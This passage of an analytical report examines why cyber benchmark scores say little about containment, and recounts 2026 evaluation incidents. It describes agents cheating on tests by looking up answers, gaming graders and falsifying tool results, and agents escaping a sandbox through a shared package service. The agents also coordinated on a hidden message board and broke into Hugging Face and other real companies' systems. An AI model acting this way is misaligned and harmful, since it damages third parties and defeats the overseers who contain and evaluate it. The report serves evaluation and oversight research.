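The effect of known solutions is harder to assess. CyberGym's flaws are public, so a model's training data may describe them. Wang and colleagues compared four models' results on flaws disclosed before and after their training data ended, and found no significant difference, though the later samples were small. More recently, OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 100% for the model on another benchmark, ExploitBench. As noze points out, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The score may have dropped partly because the new flaws were harder and partly because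 they were unfamiliar to the model.

A model's name may not identify which version the testers ran. Epoch AI, a research group, found that some people had judged Claude Mythos Preview by tests of an early version that was much weaker than the one Anthropic released to its partners. Microsoft's CTI-REALM was one of these tests, according to jc-aiwiki, which summarises Epoch AI's analysis.

These effects can combine in ways a reader can't separate. In the ExploitGym paper, GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of the tasks. OpenAI later reported 25.95% for the same model on the same benchmark, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. A longer time limit could explain the difference. So could a looser success test, since counting attacks through unintended flaws would have raised the paper's figure to 23.4%. Without the settings, a reader can't reconcile the two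 numbers.

### Cheating on cyber tests

An agent can also pass a task by cheating. CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its past test records for this. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, distinguishes two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing what the task was meant to measure.

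CAISI found that models sometimes passed benchmark tasks without solving them as intended. On Cybench, GPT-5 searched the internet for write-ups of old competition challenges, found the secret string in one and submitted it. On CVE-Bench, agents had to attack a server through a particular known flaw, but the grader checked only whether the attack had the right effect. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. It instead overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data, and the grader recorded a success.

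Successful cheating of this sort accounted for at least 0.3% of the Cybench records and 4.8% of those from CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a secret string on at least one Cybench task, but none of the guesses worked.

A later study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), found much more cheating. It tested 22 models on 23 security tasks and audited every run. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed in 41.5% of runs but solved the task without cheating in only 26.1%. Cheating produced a pass in about 15% of runs, roughly fifty times CAISI's rate for Cybench. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the models and settings differed and CAISI called its figures lower bounds. But a buyer can't assume that cheating has a negligible effect on a score.

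Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating. Some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure, which matters for anyone who plans to contain an agent with written rules.

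Testers also cannot rely on the agent to admit cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CyberScoop reports that the institute found the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

One remedy is to restrict agents' outbound internet access. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it will run coding tests fully offline, and will let agents in cyber tests install software packages and visit only approved sites. These restrictions help contain the agent and also make its score more reliable, because an agent with open internet access can raise its score by looking up answers.

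### Why a score can't support a containment claim

Suppose the company that sells the medical scan viewer tries the same bug-finding fleet in two setups. The model, harness and budget are the same in both, and every tool the agents need is already installed.

In the closed setup, the agents work in a virtual machine with a copy of the code, no passwords and no outbound access. In the open setup, they work on a company server with unrestricted internet access, and all twenty share an administrator password for the company's cloud account, which holds scans from several hospitals.

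The company runs CyberGym in both setups, and the fleet scores 90% each time, so a reader who knows only the score can't tell which setup produced it. A CyberGym score depends only on the 1,507 final inputs. The grader runs each input on two copies of a program and records whether they crash. An agent in the open setup can copy the hospital scans to a stranger's server and still pass a task by submitting the right malformed image. The same file passes the same task in the closed setup, where the agent has no password to use and no connection to send anything over.

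Siddik argues in the July 2026 review of cyber-capable agents that cyber evaluations normally test whether the agent completed the task. The tools, memory, network access and privileges that made completion possible are, in Siddik's words, "background detail rather than the object of study." A reader can't infer them from the result, because many combinations of tools and privileges lead to the same one. Siddik adds that the benchmarks aren't directly comparable with one another and don't estimate the real-world risk of autonomous attacks.

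Testers often describe their environment along with the score. FrontierCyber's design includes controlled network access, and ExploitGym places its targets in containers. Readers can learn about containment from these descriptions, but they would learn just as much if the agent had solved nothing. The descriptions also cover only the evaluation environment, not the customer's.

A high score is weak evidence that a team builds good sandboxes. The two may be somewhat correlated, since a competent security team could produce both, but teams raise a CyberGym score by getting more out of a model, and they can be excellent at that without having thought about firewalls. OpenAI's models were among the best at cyber tests when one of its evaluations reached Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026.

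### How to use the score

A cyber benchmark score is most useful to the person who designs the limits on what an agent can do. It gives a rough idea of how capable an agent those limits may have to contain, so a higher score calls for stronger evidence that they will hold. Company safety frameworks similarly tie safeguards to capability thresholds.

Some results, such as those on ExploitGym's 193 Linux kernel tasks, bear more directly on containment. In these tasks, the agent's program starts inside a sandbox, and the secret string is outside it. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and ordinary containers on one machine share it, so an agent that can exploit the kernel may be able to leave its container. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the tasks and Claude Mythos Preview solved 12. With standard defences on, GPT-5.5 solved eight and Claude Mythos Preview solved three. Each task gives the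 agent a known flaw in a vulnerable kernel, so these results don't measure the chance of escape from an up-to-date system. They suggest that a designer shouldn't rely only on a container running on an unpatched kernel to hold such a model.

FrontierCyber offers some evidence about current software. GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in a widely used database system and used it to run its own code on the server. It also broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, though Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox for that test. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That is encouraging for containment, but it covers only one model at one time. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

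A designer should use the highest credible score, from the best harness and a long budget, because the limits have to hold when the agent performs at its best. Even that score may understate the risk from a fleet. If each of 100 agents had an independent 1% chance of getting out of its sandbox during a job, at least one would get out in about 63% of jobs. Agents built on the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

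Testers often turn off misuse safeguards to measure a model's maximum capability, so a buyer who wants to know what the product can do needs a score measured with the safeguards on. ExploitGym's main results, in which GPT-5.5 scored 120, come from special access programmes that disable the filters. With OpenAI's default filters restored, as an ordinary customer would get the model, GPT-5.5 stopped making progress on any exploit and would have scored zero. The filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent had used a single tool.

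Companies now sell versions of a model with different safeguards as separate products. Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block cybersecurity work, and Claude Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted and access limited to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI likewise planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers at first. Buyers should ask which configuration a score comes from before relying on it. Whoever designs the limits should still plan for the higher score, because the skill remains in the model and a filter can fail.

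## Why developers publish scores and say little about containment

Companies rarely explain why they leave something out of a launch, so there is little direct evidence of their motives. An outsider can still compare what each possible explanation would predict with what companies have published. Several of the eight explanations below may apply to the same launch.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Documented or inferred |
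|---|---|---|
| Few shared tests exist for containment | Companies publish even unflattering safety results where they have a measure | Partly documented |
| Scores attract customers, investors and press | Scores come first in a launch, next to those of rivals | Placement documented, motive inferred |
| Someone else runs the environment | A company describes limits for products it hosts and not for those its customers host | Documented, with exceptions |
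| Internal risk processes start from capability tests | Scores are ready by launch day | Process documented, effect on launches inferred |
| Details could help attackers | Companies state limits in general terms and withhold specifics | Inferred |
| A specific promise can prove false | Companies give exact past results and vague promises | Inferred |
| Misuse safeguards pass for containment | Safety sections deal only with customers | Substitution documented, confusion inferred |
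| The developer lacks the evidence | Tests are missing or have gone badly | Reported for unreleased models, inferred for products |

### Few shared tests for containment

A company can run a public cyber benchmark such as CyberGym and compare its score with other companies' results. Almost no similar benchmarks exist for containment, partly because containment depends on how each system is installed. The company with the medical scan viewer could run the same fleet in a closed setup or an open one, so the seller couldn't describe the fleet's containment with one number.

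When Anthropic has a way to measure a safety property, it has published even unflattering results, which suggests that good publicity isn't its only concern. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

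Anthropic has also published a figure related to containment. It reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs, as the Axios reporter Mills (2026) notes in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial tests, in which the model couldn't solve the task without escaping. The figure doesn't show how often the sandbox stopped these attempts, which readers also need to know.

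The lack of shared tests is a better explanation for missing containment scores than for missing containment claims, because a developer can describe its containment without a benchmark. OpenAI, for example, wrote that Codex runs with network access off by default, and any company that knows its own settings could write a similar sentence.

### Customers, investors and the press

Sakana AI opened its Fugu-Cyber launch with two scores and a comparison with rival models, as a company would if it expected scores to help sell the model. Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 also mixed security with commerce. The model was available only through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use it to find and patch flaws in important software. On one page, Anthropic described the model's success at finding flaws, the restricted access and the price of $25 per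 million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the launch "very much a PR play" and said it had worked, because many reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points. *Against credulous AI hype*, a forum post, suggests that Anthropic may also have been addressing investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it could have been building excitement about a model that wasn't ready for release. The placement of the scores and the price is documented, but these explanations of motive are outsiders' guesses.

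Sales can't be the whole explanation, because safety also attracts customers. In a profile of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under the heading "Safety leads to sales", Fortune observes that businesses care about many of the questions Anthropic's safety researchers study, such as whether a model follows instructions. Those businesses would presumably also like to hear about a good sandbox. Even Heidy Khlaaf, a harsh critic of Anthropic, thinks safety has marketing value. Quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she accuses the company of having marketed itself with a "veneer of safety".

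Strong cyber skills can also cost a company money. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after someone found a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to both, as Mike Masnick recounts in Techdirt. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 is weaker at cyber offence partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training.

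Commercial pressure explains why developers feature scores, but it doesn't fully explain why they say little about containment. The shortage of containment tests also contributes. Buyers can rank products by CyberGym score but not by how well their sandboxes contain an agent, so a sandbox is harder to advertise.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

People can read Claude Mythos Preview's score of 83.1% on CyberGym as a warning or as an advertisement. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* took the launch as a warning. It described a model that its developer considered too dangerous for general release, and it attributed the danger to general improvements rather than special cyber training. If so, other developers' models would probably become dangerous in the same way.

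Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, compared the score with the 66.6% scored by Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and saw solid incremental progress but no "nightmarish leap". Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, also judged the model only incrementally better, and wrote that "we were played". Schneier said in an interview, posted on Schneier on Security as *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, that many smaller models were just as capable.

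The size of the improvement depends on the measure and the baseline. A rise from 66.6% to 83.1% sounds modest as a gain of 16.5 percentage points, but it also means the share of failed tasks fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Epoch AI later used an updated figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would shrink the gain to about nine points and the fall in failures to about a third.

Epoch AI got further by separating two skills, finding flaws and exploiting them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. CyberGym measured this jump poorly because the best models' scores were already close to its practical maximum.

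The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily audited software library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI also cites a startup, AISLE, which claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

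The sceptics were partly right about the model's ability to find flaws but wrong about its ability to exploit them, and Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were more than hype. Masnick's guess that the truth lay somewhere between marketing and due caution holds up well. But the dispute was about how capable the model was, and customers could not have learned from its outcome which systems the model's agents could reach.

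### The case for the developers

The best defence of publishing a cyber score prominently is that it may be an honest warning to people who will never use the product. Someone who maintains a web server needs to know how soon attackers will have a tool that can exploit its flaws. The quality of Anthropic's sandbox doesn't change that timing, since another developer may soon release a similar model with no sandbox, so the score matters much more to this audience than the containment claim.

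Anthropic's conduct fits this defence fairly well. It gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and it donated $4 million to open-source security groups in addition to the usage credits. *Against credulous AI hype* quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who argues that withholding the model was a real sacrifice because a release could have pushed Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The post objects that he gives no source for his estimate, and that a company loses nothing by withholding a model it isn't ready to sell. Both objections are reasonable. The donations and credits are better evidence of sincerity than the lost revenue, though they also helped introduce the product to large customers.

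Amodei has defended such warnings in general. In an August 2026 passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei blames the public's low opinion of AI on long-standing distrust of companies and governments, and doubts that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would help. He has an obvious interest in this argument, but it explains why a company might publish alarming results about its own product.

Developers can also answer that a launch post is the wrong place to look for containment claims. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't selling commercially. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, honesty, agent safety and the model's capacity for sabotage, according to Anthropic's abstract. A launch post couldn't hold all that, and it would be unfair to fault a company for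 omitting from the post what it had covered at length elsewhere.

This answer works only for companies that publish such cards, and the cards often cover only the model. One sentence on containment and a link to the details would also add very little to the length of a launch post.

### Safetywashing

Critics of AI companies already used the word "safetywashing" for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measured a model's capability, so a developer could raise its safety scores simply by training a bigger model.

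To check, they gathered the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores on which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

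Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. By comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. On other safety tests, more capable models did worse. They were easier to talk out of their refusals, with correlations between −28% and −43%, and more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

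Ren and colleagues also found that a benchmark's creators can't control how others use it. Google DeepMind reported one set of questions from a bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators had included those questions only for comparison.

The study applies to cyber scores less directly than its title suggests. Ren and colleagues included a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge but scored it in reverse, so that more knowledge meant a lower safety score. The correlation with capability was −86.0%, and they concluded that tests of this kind are not prone to safetywashing. A company that reports a high CyberGym score as a capability is describing it accurately. It would be safetywashing only if it offered the score as evidence that the product was safe, which Sakana AI did not do. The study also left out areas of safety without established benchmarks, and it didn't test containment.

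In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues describe a "weaker form" of safetywashing, in which companies keep their safety frameworks general and choose which evidence to disclose. This describes a launch with an exact score and a vague commitment to safety better than the stronger charge does. Neither Staufer and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues show why companies do this. Ren and colleagues name public relations as one cause, especially under public or regulatory pressure, but they measured correlations between tests, not companies' intentions.

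### When someone else runs the environment

Developers may say little about containment because they can't vouch for a firewall they don't run. If so, a company should describe containment for the products it hosts and say less about those its customers set up. OpenAI did roughly that. It hosts ChatGPT Agent, which has a documented sandbox. But Staufer and colleagues list AgentKit, OpenAI's tool for customers to build their own agents, among platforms that generally offered optional guardrails and little information about built-in protection. The comparison is useful because both products come from the same company, with the same lawyers and attitude to publicity.

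The index also shows why perhaps no one can make a complete claim about containment. When a business builds an agent on someone else's platform, each controls part of the result, but the platform's owner can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the model.

Whether a developer documents a sandbox seems to depend more on control of the harness than on ownership of the machine. OpenAI documents one for Codex even on the user's own computer, which it can do because it wrote the harness. Perplexity has no documented sandbox for Comet, despite having direct access to the environment in which Comet works.

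### Risk processes that begin with capability

Large developers test a model for dangerous abilities before launch because their safety frameworks tie precautions to capability thresholds. Anthropic says in the Opus 4.6 system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy mandates these evaluations. Developers therefore have the results available for marketing on launch day. They don't have to produce a containment report by then unless their framework requires one.

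Researchers have had similar priorities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, observe that safety assessment has historically concentrated on capabilities. They also warn that tests of a model on its own may not predict how an agent built on it behaves, because the agent receives different information and can take different actions. A developer can therefore publish a long report on tests of the model without having examined the product.

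This explanation accounts for Anthropic and OpenAI better than for smaller companies. Of the five agents from Chinese companies in the index, only one had a documented safety framework, yet some came with research papers on their skill at operating computers. Companies evidently don't need a formal risk process to produce capability results. Where that process exists, it can also produce safeguard tests, like those in Anthropic's cards. It remains unproved that starting the process with capability leads companies to write launch posts that cover only capability.

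### Secrecy and liability

A description of a defence can help an attacker. If the scan company announced that its firewall ignored a certain kind of traffic, an intruder would know which kind to use. But the company would give nothing away by saying that its agents have no outbound access. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to hide that a sandbox exists, though it is a good reason to withhold particular rules, software versions and unrepaired weaknesses.

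OpenAI's Codex documentation describes both the limits and their known gaps, which suggests that the danger of disclosing them is manageable. HubSpot may have withheld its penetration test results to protect its defences, or because the results were unimpressive. It is hard to test whether a developer is staying silent for security reasons, because one with nothing to report would be silent too.

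Legal caution is a more plausible explanation. A containment claim covers every future run, so a single failure can disprove it. The company might then face angry customers and perhaps a complaint that it had misled them. A score describes a test that has already taken place, so if the company ran the test honestly, nothing that happens later can make the score false.

A cautious company would therefore publish exact results and vague promises, and that pattern is easy to find. Anthropic gave an exact rate for Opus 5.5's escape attempts, but told Axios only that it "may slow down or hold back" when safety requires it. The company could carry on in any situation without contradicting that statement. Its more specific commitments have drawn criticism. When it amended one of its core safety principles, Khlaaf could point to the change as a retreat.

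No company in these examples has said that fear of liability kept it quiet, so that motive is an inference. A company can also avoid this fear by limiting a containment claim to one version, one environment and the default settings, as OpenAI does for Codex, so that it promises only what it controls.

### Misuse safeguards in the place of containment

Many launches have a section on safety, and its writer may believe that it covers everything. The safety section of Sakana AI's launch post covered only misuse safeguards, and Project Glasswing likewise limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview. Such measures address the concern people most often raise about a powerful security tool, that criminals will get hold of it.

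It is harder to establish whether anyone actually confuses containment with other safeguards. Anthropic knows the difference, since its engineers have published an article that separates the two. A security company should know it as well, but the people who write launch posts and the reporters who read them may not. The published record shows only that developers often describe other safeguards where a reader might look for containment.

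### When the developer lacks the evidence

The most worrying possibility is that a company says little about containment because it can't show that its containment works. The company may never have tested it, or may have tested it and disliked the result, and outsiders can't tell which.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this so far. More than two dozen sources described a debate inside the two companies about unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Advances in fields including cybersecurity had made these models "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

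OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies as Mills quotes them, neither company disputes that the models were hard to contain or says what limits now apply to them.

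The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills was relaying one employee's grievance. But the sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't describe the tests, so a reader can't tell whether agents broke out of sandboxes or misbehaved inside them. The two problems that Mills explains in detail are models that cheat to earn rewards in training and models that hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Both make a model harder to control, but a firewall doesn't depend on the model's honesty. The report also concerns unreleased models, and a company that struggles to contain its strongest model might still be able to contain a weaker commercial one.

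Two months earlier, Mills had reported that the companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to avoid monitoring. The count included failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and misbehaviour in 5% of 400,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents.

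Other incidents happened outside tests and led OpenAI to pause training on its most capable models until it had further safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". While that review continued, OpenAI could describe the limits it had intended to set, but not yet how often they had worked.

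## What went wrong in the cyber evaluations of 2026

In 2026, agents broke into the systems of real organisations during cyber tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In another test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents tried to deceive real people. Most testers had believed the agents couldn't reach the internet.

The cases are easy to confuse because they became public within weeks of one another. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on how they differ. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, the Anthropic and Meta tests were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI allowed internet access on purpose.

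| Case | Limit the testers relied on | What failed | Activity and detection | Harm found | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Sandbox without direct internet access | Agents got out through a shared service, and early alerts didn't stop them | Intrusion 11–13 July; OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July | Intrusion into production servers, theft of credentials and code | Hugging Face 16 July, OpenAI 21 July |
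| Anthropic, four incidents | Offline environments built by Irregular | The environments were online | From January; Anthropic found three in July and one in August | Break-ins, copied and deleted data, malicious software on 15 systems | 30 July for the first three |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Offline environment | The environment was online | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Break-in at one website | 4 August |
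| Meta at Irregular | Offline environment | The environment was online | Dates not published | Break-in at one company, changes to its systems | Early August |
| Google at Irregular | Offline environment | The environment was online | May; Google learned of it at the end of July | Break-ins at three companies, reportedly no data taken | 18 September |
| UK AISI | Virtual machines, with internet access allowed | Nobody watched the runs live or set clear rules for using the internet | 25–28 July; AISI noticed on 28 July | None found | 4 August |

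### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents in the Hugging Face case were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents must produce working attacks on known flaws. Each agent had a sandbox without direct internet access, but it could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that was connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" in its first post about the incident.

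This setup is like the scan example, where an agent needs one download from a library server. Blocking each agent's own connection wasn't enough, because the package service had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. Agents found these flaws and reached the internet through the service.

The service also let the agents communicate with one another. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but on 12 May, during a training run, one agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the result a message board, on which agents exchanged requests, credentials and methods for getting online.

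OpenAI had several chances to stop this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw agents using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

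On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service knocked it offline. Staff responding to the outage found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. They rebuilt it, removed the shared login and blocked the route they knew about. OpenAI says the people leading the response didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other staff had seen it a week earlier. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

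Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

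Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's security tool raised the decisive alert on 19 July, when agents were already attacking OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI went public on 21 July.

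OpenAI noticed the intrusion eight days after it began and 22 days after the June alert. Martin told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in all these cases, but that is only partly true of this one. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these evaluations. Its network monitoring did raise an alert in June, but staff decided to let the run continue.

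In its first public account, a preliminary post on 21 July, OpenAI said that agents had escaped through an unknown flaw and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It didn't mention the message board, the warning signs in May or the June alert, so someone who read only that post would have thought the company had caught the problem much sooner than it did. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published its full technical report on 26 August.

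### The independent assessment

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under six days, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's analysis supports this explanation. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

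OpenAI first said that the agents were after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it into accepting answers they had already obtained by cheating. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in.

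In OpenAI's case, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, and some agents gave up on their own tasks to run experiments for the group. A designer who tests one agent at a time would miss this. So would anyone who estimates a fleet's risk from one agent's chance of escaping, because that calculation treats each escape as a separate event.

The assessment also casts doubt on records of what an agent did, a common source of containment evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that around 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool results that agents had falsified. The falsifications all appeared to be small trials. OpenAI's technical report says none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different logs. Either way, investigators need records that the agents couldn't have altered.

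Wijk and colleagues disclose several limits of their work. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with them, and could remove non-public information. They say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

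They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went or whether the planned remedies were adequate. Their report is good evidence of how the agents behaved and cooperated, but it is not an outside review of OpenAI's containment.

### Offline environments that were online

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. It notified the tester and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

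All three incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, the company behind the FrontierCyber benchmark. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. This containment claim was false. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were connected to the internet, and neither company had checked, so the agents didn't have to break out of anything to get online.

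In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the activity.

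While collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR in August, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. They included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other work, and found no other case as serious as these four.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In its later assessment, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The assessment also reports that Opus 4.7 deleted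 some of the company's records, a harm the July post didn't mention.

Irregular's environments affected three other developers. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during a supposedly offline test at Irregular. The fictional target again had the same name as a real site. The model found and used credentials for operating the site, but Irregular has identified no damage beyond the site's own data. This case is separate from the Hugging Face intrusion.

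Meta confirmed its own case in early August. According to Fortune (2026), a model had exploited a flaw in another company's service after a misconfiguration at Irregular gave it internet access. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems. The News reports that Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

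Google's case was the last to become public, though it happened in May. During a test by Irregular, Gemini models got into three companies' systems, in one case by guessing passwords, and ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real. Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the models reportedly retrieved no information. Google learned of the intrusions at the end of July but judged that they didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them on 18 September after the Wall Street Journal asked about them (Willison, 2026).

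Google's reason was that the models had caused no harm and had stopped by themselves. That may be fair to the three companies, but anyone judging whether Google's tests were contained would want to know that an environment meant to be offline had been online, whatever the models did with the connection. The four developers' cases shouldn't count as four independent containment failures, because the developers all relied on one tester, and one kind of mistake could affect them all.

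### Why 6 in 141,006 is not a containment failure rate

In six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, an agent broke into somebody's real systems. But containment had already failed in any supposedly offline test that started with a working internet connection, and the six don't include runs in which the agent solved its task without using that connection.

The failure rate can't be calculated from the July disclosure, which doesn't say how many runs were meant to be offline or how many of those had internet access. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because it thought the model could have obtained internet access in them, which doesn't mean that the model had access in every one or tried to get it.

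The published count is consistent with different rates of containment failure and attack. If 1,000 of the runs took place in misconfigured environments and the rest in sealed ones, containment failed 1,000 times and agents attacked real systems in 0.6% of the runs where they could. If only 60 runs were in misconfigured environments, containment failed 60 times and the attack rate was 10%.

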